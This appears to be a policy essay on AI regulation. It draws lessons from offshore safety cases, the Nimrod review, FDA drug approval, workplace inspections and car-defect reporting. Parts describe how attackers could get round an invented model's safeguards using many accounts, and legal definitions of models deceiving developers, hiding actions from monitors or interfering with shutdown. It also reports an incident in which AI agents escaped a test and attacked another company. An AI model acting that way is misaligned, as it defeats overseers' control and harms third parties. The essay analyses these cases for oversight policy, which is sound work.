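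The U.K.'s offshore safety regulations took effect on May 31, 1993, and operators had finished putting them into practice by November 1995 (Baily, 1996, *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*). In a safety case, an operator must identify the hazards that could cause a major accident, show how it controls them, and show that people could shelter and escape. Operating without a safety case that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has accepted is a crime. HSE's acceptance does not certify the platform as safe, so the operator remains responsible if its argument is wrong.

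### Accidents since 1988

No accident on a British offshore installation has since killed nearly as many people, but this is weak evidence that safety cases work, because disasters of that size were rare before 1988 too. A comparison between countries is more useful. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster, which killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, found that offshore workers died at more than four times the rate per hour worked in American waters as in European waters between 2004 and 2009, though many of the same companies operated in both. The United States relied on detailed rules, while Britain and Norway put more of the responsibility on operators. But the European countries also differed from one another, and from the United States, in how they trained workers and funded regulators, so safety cases can't explain the whole gap.

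Britain also kept fixed rules. In 1989, before Cullen reported, the government required operators to fit emergency valves that could cut a platform off from its pipelines. The rule directly addressed the cause of the later explosions in the Piper Alpha disaster, and an inspector could check compliance by looking for the valves and testing them.

British records also show that accepted safety cases did not guarantee good maintenance. HSE inspected nearly 100 installations between 2004 and 2007 and found that companies often did not have a clear picture of how much safety-critical maintenance was overdue. Major and significant leaks of oil and gas rose from 61 in 2008-09 to 85 in 2009-10. In *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, Thompson and Taylor (2018) asked how the industry could make safety cases more relevant.

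Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to the safety case method. She says people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, when they should look for ways it could fail. She also suspected that industry preferred such regimes partly for commercial reasons. In a reply on the US Chemical Safety Board's website, Wilkinson said complying had been neither cheap nor easy and had made operators take much more responsibility for managing risk. Both can be right, because an operator may work hard on a safety case and still look for the wrong evidence, as happened in the best-documented failure.

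### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because leaking fuel touched a hot air duct. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod fleet with a Ministry of Defence team only a year or two before, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

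In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the safety case should have prevented the accident. In passages quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. BAE's engineers had examined the part of the aircraft where the fire probably started, but rated a fire there improbable. The company presented the work as finished without telling the ministry that it had left more than 40% of the hazards open. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading BAE's reports.

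The consultants' fees came to more than £3 million, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. Haddon-Cave (2017) later called the result "paper safety". He listed its symptoms, including excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and audits that checked only the process. He had recommended calling the documents "risk cases", so that writers would start from what could go wrong. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected that one, according to a presentation by the UK MAA (2014), the military aviation regulator set up after his report.

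QinetiQ's failure is especially relevant to AI policy because several American proposals rely on independent reviewers. Independence did not help in the Nimrod's case because the reviewer did not read the documents. An AI company could easily produce a safety case of several hundred pages, most of it written by its own models, and an overworked official might read little more than the summary.

### A safety case for Heron

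Suppose the developer wants to release Heron on its own servers and must address the risk that a customer uses it to make a biological weapon. A short version of the safety case, with invented figures, might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Releasing Heron will not significantly raise the chance that someone without expert training causes an outbreak |
| Argument | Heron could give useful help with its safeguards off, but they block almost every dangerous request, and the company closes the accounts of people who keep trying |
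| Evidence | Testers got past the safeguards in 2 of 2,000 attempts; monitors flagged half of the failed attempts |
| Conditions | The model's files remain secure, and nobody connects Heron to laboratory equipment |

The inspector should examine most closely whether the evidence supports the argument. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, and each failure has a 50% chance of getting the account closed, an attacker has about a 1 in 500 chance of succeeding before losing the account. With 100 accounts, the chance of at least one success is about 18%. If the monitors catch only 5% of real failures, because real attackers disguise their requests better than the testers did, that chance rises to about 86%.

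The safeguards may therefore matter less than how easily a banned customer can come back. The inspector could reject the case until the company checks the identity of anyone asking detailed questions about pathogens, or accept it for a limited group of customers. A pass mark for refusals wouldn't lead to either response, and a developer could let banned customers return while complying fully with its own framework, if that framework didn't mention repeat accounts.

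The inspector should also ask what the company left out. Theft is an obvious gap, since a thief could remove the safeguards. The company concedes that Heron could help, which makes its case easier to judge. If it had claimed that Heron couldn't help, the inspector would have had to decide whether the company's testers had tried hard enough to find that ability.

Feakins and colleagues criticise most existing work on AI safety cases for starting too late. Developers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong, whereas aircraft engineers argue from decisions made throughout the design and treat a safe test flight as only one part of the evidence. A fuller case for Heron would explain what biological material the company removed from the training data, and it would stay open to revision until the company withdrew the model. Offshore operators must likewise revise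 their cases when they make a significant change to an installation.

Safety cases may not carry over to AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that traditional safety cases assume a stable design and known ways of failing, which general-purpose models lack. It proposes reusable templates with standard types of claim, argument and evidence. Templates would help small teams and make cases easier to compare. They could also bring back the box-ticking that Haddon-Cave described, since an inspector who sees a completed template may not ask what it leaves out. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks that writing safety cases makes people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

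### What current rules choose

The European Union has gone furthest in putting a standard into force. Developers can choose to follow its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that don't sign the code must show compliance in another way. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models and names four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

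Each company defines its own levels of risk under the code and decides which are acceptable. It must include at least one level that its model has not yet reached, and allow a margin for error. When it releases the model, it sends the European Commission's AI Office a report that justifies the release and describes foreseeable conditions in which the justification would fail. The report is close to a safety case, except that the company doesn't have to wait for anyone to accept it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, fine companies and restrict a model, so it can challenge a poor justification after the release.

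American proposals divide the work differently.

| Rule or proposal | Status, December 2026 | Main standard | Who judges whether the risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, under a law in force | Company's own risk levels, justified in a report | Company first; the Commission can challenge |
| California SB 53 | In force | Company's own framework | Company |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government-set standards | Commerce Department |
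| FRONTIER Act | July bill, since revised | Company's own framework, which must be adequate | Licensed auditor |
| California's recommendations | Not law | State baseline standards, plus outside checks | State officials and licensed auditors |

The SAFE AI draft would have the Commerce Department, rather than the company, write the standards. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could require companies to "specify" and "adhere to" limits on the growth of capabilities. That wording suggests that companies would propose at least some of the limits themselves, so officials would need the expertise to tell when a proposed limit was too generous.

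Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed auditors would judge whether a very large developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The act has no binding federal safety standards, and Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation favours the flexibility this gives. But two developers with similar models could get opposite verdicts from different auditors.

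ARI (2026) proposes a compromise in which every covered developer would publish its own framework and the federal government would hold all of them to minimum standards. Such standards could require each framework to cover certain risks, state a measurable threshold for each risk and name the person who decides. Officials could then reject a framework that had no threshold for biological risk without knowing the best way to test for it.

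California faces the same choice over a law already in force. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe its thresholds, its safeguards, and how it uses national and international standards, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists early decisions that will shape the state's approach for years, including how detailed the frameworks should be, which companies to cover, and how officials should sort information about incidents. More detailed frameworks would give the attorney general specific commitments to enforce, but they could also discourage a company from adopting a better test midyear if officials treated any departure from the framework as a violation.

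The state may soon have to decide more than that. In September 2026 Governor Newsom asked for ways to have outsiders verify the frameworks, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations that followed in November would have the state set its own baseline standards, drawing on national and international ones, and require developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. The state could also cap the computing power a company uses to have AI do AI research, as Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Inspectors could easily check a computing cap or a shutdown demonstration, but they would need more judgment to apply the baseline standards. The legislature returns on December 7, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through.

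### How much risk is acceptable

Any of these standards has to allow some risk, because the only way to remove all of it is not to build the model. British law handles this by requiring a company to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adopting a precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

Suppose a precaution would halve Heron's yearly chance of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people, from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. That would save an average of 0.1 lives a year. If a regulator values preventing a death at $10 million, the precaution is worth $1 million a year. If a cost is "grossly disproportionate" when it exceeds ten times the benefit, Heron must adopt the precaution unless it costs more than $10 million a year.

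The method fails for the largest risks. Feakins and colleagues note that even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe would make the severity look infinite, and suggest that the British principle eases the problem. The principle helps only if someone can estimate the probability. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people comes to an average of 8,000 deaths a year, or $80 billion a year by the same arithmetic. At one in a trillion, the figure would be $80,000 a year. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart for a model like Heron, so a company could justify almost any level of spending by choosing its estimate.

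Britain also sets limits on risk that companies may not exceed, even when reducing the risk would be expensive. HSE treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, who benefit less from the activity and have less choice about it. For a single accident that could kill 50 or more people, the limit is an estimated 1 in 5,000 a year. SB 53 also defines a catastrophic incident using a threshold of about 50 deaths, but it doesn't limit how likely such an incident may be.

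Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", the Associated Press reported. Even spread over 50 years, that would be about 1 in 170 a year, roughly 30 times HSE's limit. The comparison is loose, since Amodei was guessing about the whole technology and HSE's limit is for one industrial site. But some feared outcomes of AI are far worse than 50 deaths, which would be a reason for a stricter limit than HSE's.

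HSE's limits grew out of an inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station, Sizewell B. In 1987 the inquiry called for HSE to publish its thinking on tolerable risk so that the public could debate it, and HSE did so the following year. Nothing comparable has happened for AI. SB 53 leaves the choice of limit to the company, and the FRONTIER Act leaves it to the auditor. Auditors are well placed to judge whether a company's evidence supports its claims, but how much danger the public should bear for a better model isn't a technical question. Elected officials, or a regulator who answers to them, ought to set the limit openly, even if they can express it only as a list of abilities that a model may not have without particular safeguards.

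### Evidence on whether the method works

The quickest way to find out whether AI safety cases are a usable legal standard is to test the people who would review them. A body such as UK AISI could write a realistic case for an existing model and plant ten errors in it, such as a monitoring figure taken from easy examples or a hazard marked as resolved without a reason. Several teams of officials and auditors would review the case separately, and the organisers would count the errors each team found and check whether the teams agreed on accepting it. If the teams found most of the errors but disagreed about the verdict, they would need clearer limits on acceptable risk. If they missed the errors, they would do better with fixed rules, at least until they had more practice.

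Developers' past documents are a second source of evidence. For each serious incident of 2026, a reviewer could check whether the company's framework or risk report had named the hazard beforehand, and how likely the company had thought it. If most hazards were missing, companies need help finding them, perhaps through a shared list like the four risks in the EU code. If the hazards were named but rated improbable, as the fire was for the Nimrod, inspectors should spend their time challenging the ratings.

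## How much delay and cost do inspections bring, and do they reduce harm?

Inspectors need time to apply any of these standards, and a developer that has to wait loses sales and perhaps its technical lead. Americans have debated the same trade-off in medicine for decades, because companies may not sell drugs until the government has had a chance to review them.

### How approval of medicines began

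In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it as a syrup. More than 100 people died, many of them children. No law had required the company to test the syrup first. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. A manufacturer could start selling the drug if the agency did not object within 60 days.

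This default nearly let thalidomide onto the American market. In 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative, which was already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor. She kept declaring the application incomplete and asking for more data, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected thousands of babies. In 1962 Congress required manufacturers to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe. It also abolished the default, so a company now needs the FDA's explicit approval before it can sell a drug.

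A company can still begin testing a drug on people if the FDA has not objected after 30 days. Early trials usually involve fewer than 100 volunteers, so a mistake harms few people.

Drug companies have traditionally needed at least two well-controlled trials to win FDA approval, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. FDA staff check the company's data, inspect factories and trial sites, and negotiate the wording of the label. They rarely test the drug themselves, so their work is closer to reviewing a safety case than to CAISI's hands-on testing of models.

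### Fees and deadlines

From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics of the FDA complained more about slow approvals than about rejections, as Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) note in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 was a bargain in which companies would pay fees to fund the hiring of reviewers and the FDA would commit to deadlines. In 1997 Congress shortened the standard review to 10 months and kept a six-month limit for priority drugs.

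The FDA's average drug review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The extra staff and the deadlines were introduced together, so we can't tell from these figures which mattered more. If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market, but the agency risks its future funding.

The fees also made the FDA dependent on the companies it regulates. Opponents called this a dangerous conflict of interest when the law passed, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). By 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency spent reviewing new drugs.

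The FDA's review is now a small part of the time a medicine takes to reach patients. For drugs approved between 2015 and 2022 without any expedited programme, the median time from the start of human trials to the application was 7.2 years, or 8.3 years with the review included, according to *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times*. RAPS's *Is FDA Too Slow?* reports that applications a company had to resubmit took 50% to 100% longer than others, and the researchers it cites thought companies and the agency shared the blame.

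An AI law could cause delay in the same way. Thirty days of official review would be a small part of the delay if the law also required a year of trials, and the review would take longer if developers submitted incomplete evidence.

### Lives lost to slow and fast reviews

A slow review can kill people by keeping a useful drug from them. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster reviews under the US law that charges drug makers fees to fund them saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper bound for the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons was about 56,000 years. Even the lowest estimate of the years saved is two and a half times that loss.

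One drug could reverse that result. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 until 2004, when it withdrew the drug because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Reports to the FDA, which capture only a fraction of the harm, pointed to about 1,300 deaths. In 2005 David Graham, an FDA scientist, and several colleagues used patient records to estimate that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks, 44% of them fatal. If each person who died lost 16 years of life, the total loss was more than 600,000 years. Another FDA official dismissed the estimate as a mathematical model built on assumptions. A slower review might have approved Vioxx anyway. Still, a regulator that is right nearly every time can do more harm with one mistake than it prevents in years of quick decisions. This risk is more worrying for AI, where the worst accidents could be much larger.

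In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, and two colleagues tested whether deadlines make reviewers careless by comparing drugs approved just before a deadline with other drugs. After the FDA found errors in their data, they published corrected figures, which KFF Health News reported in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% later needed a severe warning or left the market, compared with 5% of the 226 others. These percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few disputed cases could change the result.

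Carpenter and colleagues' fuller study in 2012 found that approvals clustered just before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards. They suspected that reviewers rushed the final discussions of labels and risk management. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the study contained errors and omitted obvious explanations. In their own analysis, the link between approval just before a deadline and later safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". One alternative explanation is that difficult drugs both take longer to review and cause more problems later.

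A different team later found the same association. Brennan (2017) reported in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* that 32% of 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 had a later safety event, and that the rate was higher for drugs approved near a deadline. Most events were new warnings, and only three were withdrawals. The effect is probably real. It is a reason to staff an agency properly before setting its deadlines, but a weak argument against having deadlines.

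### Whether the medicines model fits AI

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell doubted that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier models. A drug is a fixed substance with a stated use, whereas a model is hard to define as a product. Regulators also cannot put probabilities on many of the feared harms, which may spread to people who never used the model, and several companies may share responsibility for one system. Carpenter and Ezell expected regulators to learn from lighter rules and better tests before attempting an approval system.

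The incidents of 2026 have given regulators real failures to count. Unlike a patient offered a drug, Hugging Face could not refuse the risk. But the product has become harder to define, because frontier models can fall below the legal computing threshold and developers keep changing models after release. Companies also cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Testing has improved too, but AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which drugs in clinical trials cannot do. *Certified Safe* (2024) favours an approval process for frontier AI but cautions that governments should seriously pursue several of its recommendations before approving any models. It notes that the FDA had already authorised more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Those devices have narrow medical purposes, so reviewers can compare their results with a doctor's diagnosis or a known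 outcome. Most uses of a general-purpose model have no such standard for comparison.

The FDA's ten-month timetable would not work for AI models, because a frontier developer may replace its best model more than once in that time. Widening access in stages fits better. Heron's developer could release the model to 100 monitored customers, then to 10,000, while officials watched for failures at each stage. The first customers would get the model sooner, but this would work only if officials could halt the expansion. Drugs approved through the FDA's expedited routes are subject to more safety actions after approval than other drugs, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, so an early release needs closer monitoring.

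A release can be delayed even without a formal review. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* cites the June shutdown of Anthropic's models as an example of the uncertainty companies face without a clear law.

### What workplace inspections changed

The FDA reviews every new medicine, so nobody can compare reviewed drugs with similar unreviewed ones. Workplaces allow a better comparison because inspectors can visit only a tiny proportion of them, as The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024) explains, and in some programmes they choose sites at random.

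California's inspectors picked workplaces at random in industries with many injuries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) used records from 1996 to 2006 to compare 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost fell by 26% relative to the comparison group. The uncertainty was wide, at about 2% to 16% for injuries and 8% to 40% for costs (converted from the paper's logarithms). The researchers found no loss of jobs or sales, and inspected firms were no more likely to close.

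The inspectors chose workplaces at random, but the researchers did not know the full list they had chosen from and had to build the comparison group themselves, so the Department of Labor's review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rates the evidence as "moderate". The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which supports the result. Levine (2012) told Congress that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year, but that claim depends on the cost estimate, which is less precise than the injury estimate.

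The same researchers then studied a federal programme that used a lottery to assign inspections, covering 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports that, in the pre-specified analysis, an inspection cut serious injuries by about 4% over roughly four years, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. The result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The researchers again found no significant effect on business.

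The later published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates 2.4 fewer serious injuries, or 9%, over five years. The longer period probably explains part of the difference. Another likely reason is that inspectors also visited about a quarter of the unselected workplaces within three years, which hides some of the benefit in the simpler comparison. Each inspection cost about $3,400, so the agency spent between $1,400 and $4,300 to prevent one serious injury, not counting what employers spent on improvements.

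These results are good evidence that inspections need not damage businesses, and the best evidence that a visit from an inspector changes what companies do. But workplace inspectors look for visible hazards, such as an unguarded saw. The closest equivalent at an AI developer is checking computer security and test environments. The studies provide no evidence that an inspector could detect a hidden bad tendency in a model.

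Johnson and colleagues also calculated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the sites where inspections were likely to help most. Inspecting the sites with the most expected injuries would have worked nearly as well. An AI regulator could use this simpler rule immediately by spending most of its time at the developers with the worst recent incidents.

### CAISI's money and staff

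The FDA spent $680 million on drug reviews in 2008. CAISI's annual funding of $10 million has not risen since fiscal year 2024, though a loan from a government technology fund brought its working budget to about $15 million, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. IFP estimates that a minimal CAISI would need $26 million and a fully equipped one $84 million. The president requested $27 million for fiscal year 2027. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on AI testing as Britain does, CAISI would have $850 million.

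In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to give CAISI permanent legal standing and authorise $20 million a year until 2032, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money in a later spending law. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called $20 million insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts could be specially recruited.

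In July, the day after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Obernolte told a hearing that CAISI needed "closer to $100 million a year". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that CAISI could use more money, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Kratsios wanted experts to join the government for limited "tours of duty". That would help with recruitment but also put people who expect to return to the industry in charge of testing it.

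IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million would pay for at most 28 people, with nothing left for computers or contractors. The money must also pay for test design, which would cost a fully equipped CAISI more than running the tests.

### A queue of 24 models

Suppose developers release 24 frontier models a year and a team of ten needs 30 days to review each one. The reviews would take 720 team-days a year. Two teams working every day of the year would have 730, just enough if the models arrive evenly, two a month.

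Developers are unlikely to space their releases evenly, because a company whose rival has launched a stronger model wants to respond quickly. If six models arrive in January, the office needs six teams to finish inspecting them all in 30 days. With two teams, it finishes two in January, two in February and two in March, while more models arrive. If the year's other 18 models arrive evenly over the remaining months, two teams will not catch up until the end of the year.

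| Teams of ten | Staff cost a year | Wait for the last of the six | Time to clear the backlog | Share of the year spent on reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $7 million | 90 days | 11 months | nearly all |
| 3 | $10.5 million | 60 days | about 2 months | two-thirds |
| 4 | $14 million | 60 days | under a month | half |
| 6 | $21 million | 30 days | none | one-third |

A third team removes most of the backlog for $3.5 million a year. Six teams would cost slightly more than the $20 million in the House bill and would have no releases to review for two-thirds of the year, though they could spend that time retesting models already in use or building new tests. The numbers are invented, but any office that hires only enough people for an average month will have long queues after a busy month.

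Reviewers also cost far less than the delay they prevent. If Heron were going to earn $2 billion a year, a 30-day wait would postpone about $165 million of sales, though the loss would be smaller because some customers would keep paying for the developer's older model. Ten reviewers would cost about $290,000 for the same 30 days, so even a developer that resented the review would do better to pay for more reviewers than to wait in a queue. If officials also reviewed models before internal use, the wait would slow research, which worries people who fear losing ground to China.

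### When the review runs late

Both OpenAI's plan of June 2026 and the American AI Security Act, with its 30-day review, would let a developer go ahead if the government missed its deadline. In the example with six models and two teams, whether developers may go ahead after a missed deadline determines how many models get a full review.

| If time runs out | Models fully reviewed before release | Longest wait |
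|---|---|---|
| The developer may release | 2 of 6 | 30 days |
| One 30-day extension, then the developer may release | 4 of 6 | 60 days |
| No release without a decision | 6 of 6 | 90 days |

Officials could give each of the six models only ten days of a team's time instead of releasing four unreviewed, but then no model would get a full review. A developer with something to hide could also submit its model in a busy month.

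The Institute for Security and Technology calls this rule the crux of OpenAI's plan, because it "binds least when capacity is thinnest". It suggests matching the budget to the workload or replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension. It doubts that more computing power would solve the problem, because tests need fairly little of it and the real shortage is of experts and classified facilities. In OpenAI's defence, the plan would make reviews compulsory only after CAISI had enough staff and skill, and would make developers publish the findings and their response, so the public would know if a company ignored a warning. Neither provision would help with a model that CAISI had not finished testing.

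Default release prevents an underfunded or hostile agency from stopping an industry by doing nothing, but it also gives developers a reason to prefer a weak agency. If developers couldn't release a model without a decision, every vacancy at the agency would hurt them, and they would probably lobby Congress to fill the positions, much as drug companies accepted fees in return for faster reviews. Extending the agency's deadline is a reasonable compromise, particularly if a senior official has to justify the extension in writing.

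The law should say when the review period starts. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed thalidomide for the FDA, could restart the period when an application was incomplete. A reviewer of AI models needs the same power if a developer hands over the wrong version of a model or cuts off access halfway through the tests. Otherwise a company could stall until the period ended.

### Measuring delay and harm

CAISI could start measuring delay now by recording when a developer submitted each model, when testing began and ended, and how long the developer took to fix any problem. If most of the delay came from queues, Congress could reduce it with more funding. Delay from repairs would instead mean that testing had found real faults. The records would also show whether decisions cluster just before deadlines, as drug approvals did.

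When a model is released because its review ran late, officials should still finish the review and publish the result. Congress could then see how often release by default lets through models with serious faults. The rule would be tolerable if that rarely happened.

Showing that inspections reduce harm will be harder. To detect a 9% reduction, the effect found in the workplace studies, researchers would need roughly 1,800 incidents in both the inspected and uninspected groups. If inspections halved the number of incidents, about 50 in the uninspected group and 25 in the inspected group would be enough. Five large developers are too few for such a comparison. But if more than 200 models cross the state thresholds by 2030, as analysts expect, a state could inspect smaller developers chosen by lottery and count minor incidents in both groups, such as agents gaining access they should not have.

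Someone other than the inspectors would have to count the incidents. Inspected companies will probably notice and report more of their own failures, which could make useful inspections look harmful. If independent counts still showed no fall in incidents after several years, the case for compulsory inspection would have to depend on preventing rare disasters, and a lottery of this size could not test whether inspections do that.

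## Which incidents must be reported, and what may investigators demand?

An investigation of an AI incident can start with a report from the developer, a complaint from a victim, a pattern in routine data, or a disclosure by an employee. The developer usually knows the most about the incident but also has the strongest reasons not to report it. A victim may know that someone broke into its network without learning that the intruder was an AI model. Legislators have therefore concentrated on requiring developers to report, but they disagree about which failures count and how quickly a report is due.

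### Reporting deadlines

California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer, including those too small for the law's main duties, to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, according to the law firm ZwillGen. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours, according to the text of the law that Counsel Stack publishes.

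SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical incident. The first is death or injury resulting from loss of control over a model, and the second is death or injury resulting from theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens during a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Members of the public can also report incidents. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law, so outsiders will mostly have to rely on an anonymised yearly summary.

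From January 2027, New York will give large developers 72 hours to report an incident, which the law firm Wiley noted as a clear difference from California. The 72 hours start when the developer learns of the incident, according to CIO Dive.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The code of practice, in the version that the Future of Life Institute publishes, gives a company two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A company must report an incident even if it only has a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved.

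The first report can be short. The company then updates it at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must analyse the root cause, including the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed, and describe related near misses. Staged reports largely remove the conflict between speed and accuracy. California's 15-day deadline allows a fuller first report, but officials could go two weeks without knowing about a fault that other companies' models share.

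Suppose a Heron agent breaks into another company's server during an internal test and nobody is hurt.

| Rule | Status, December 2026 | First report due | Would the company have to report the break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Probably not |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Probably not, since New York aligned key definitions with California's |
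| EU code of practice | Voluntary, under a law in force | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, within 5 days, if the AI Act covers the test |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced, House | 15 days | Probably not |

These deadlines all run from when the company learns of an incident. Anthropic took about seven months to notice one of its 2026 incidents, and it could still have met any of these deadlines by reporting it the week it noticed. A shorter deadline would not have helped it notice sooner. The EU code goes further and requires companies to look for incidents, including in police and media reports, social media and research papers.

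### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The sponsors cited the attack, but it did not inspire the bill, whose posted draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026).

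The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. These incidents include a model interfering with a lawful shutdown, a model hiding its actions from monitors, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage. They also include a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which, read literally, would cover a coding agent that misunderstood its instructions.

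But an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, so an identical event would apparently not trigger the bill's emergency power, as Tom's Hardware noted. Broadband Breakfast added that one of the models was unreleased, while the bill covers systems offered to third parties. A government lawyer could argue that the attack stopped being red-teaming when the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment". OpenAI's lawyers could then argue that it was still "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

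Some test incidents need to be exempt from reporting, because testers provoke bad behaviour deliberately and officials could not read a report on every case. The exemption should end when a model reaches a computer whose owner has not agreed to take part in the test. That is easier to establish than what the model intended or whether the test was "structured".

The bill would give the department power to subpoena documents, take testimony under oath and investigate abroad. Its provisions on preserving evidence are weaker. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu presents preserving forensic records as a way to learn from failures, but the company would have to keep the model's weights and telemetry (automatic records of what a system did) only after receiving an emergency order, which the department could issue only after deciding that a covered incident had occurred. By then, routine deletion might have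 erased the records.

### How car defects come to light

Because American carmakers certify their own vehicles, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for defects mainly once the cars are on the road.

In 1998 a researcher at the insurer State Farm told NHTSA about 21 cases in which the tread had separated from Firestone tyres, many of them on Ford Explorers. The agency did not open an investigation until May 2000, after a Houston television station reported on the crashes. Firestone recalled millions of tyres that August, and NHTSA eventually linked the failures to 271 deaths in the United States. Ford had already begun replacing the tyres in Saudi Arabia and other countries without telling the agency.

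Congress responded in 2000 with the TREAD Act. Larger manufacturers now send NHTSA regular counts of deaths, injuries, property damage claims, complaints and warranty repairs, broken down by model and component. They must also report safety recalls abroad. Analysts compare the counts with complaints drivers send directly to the agency.

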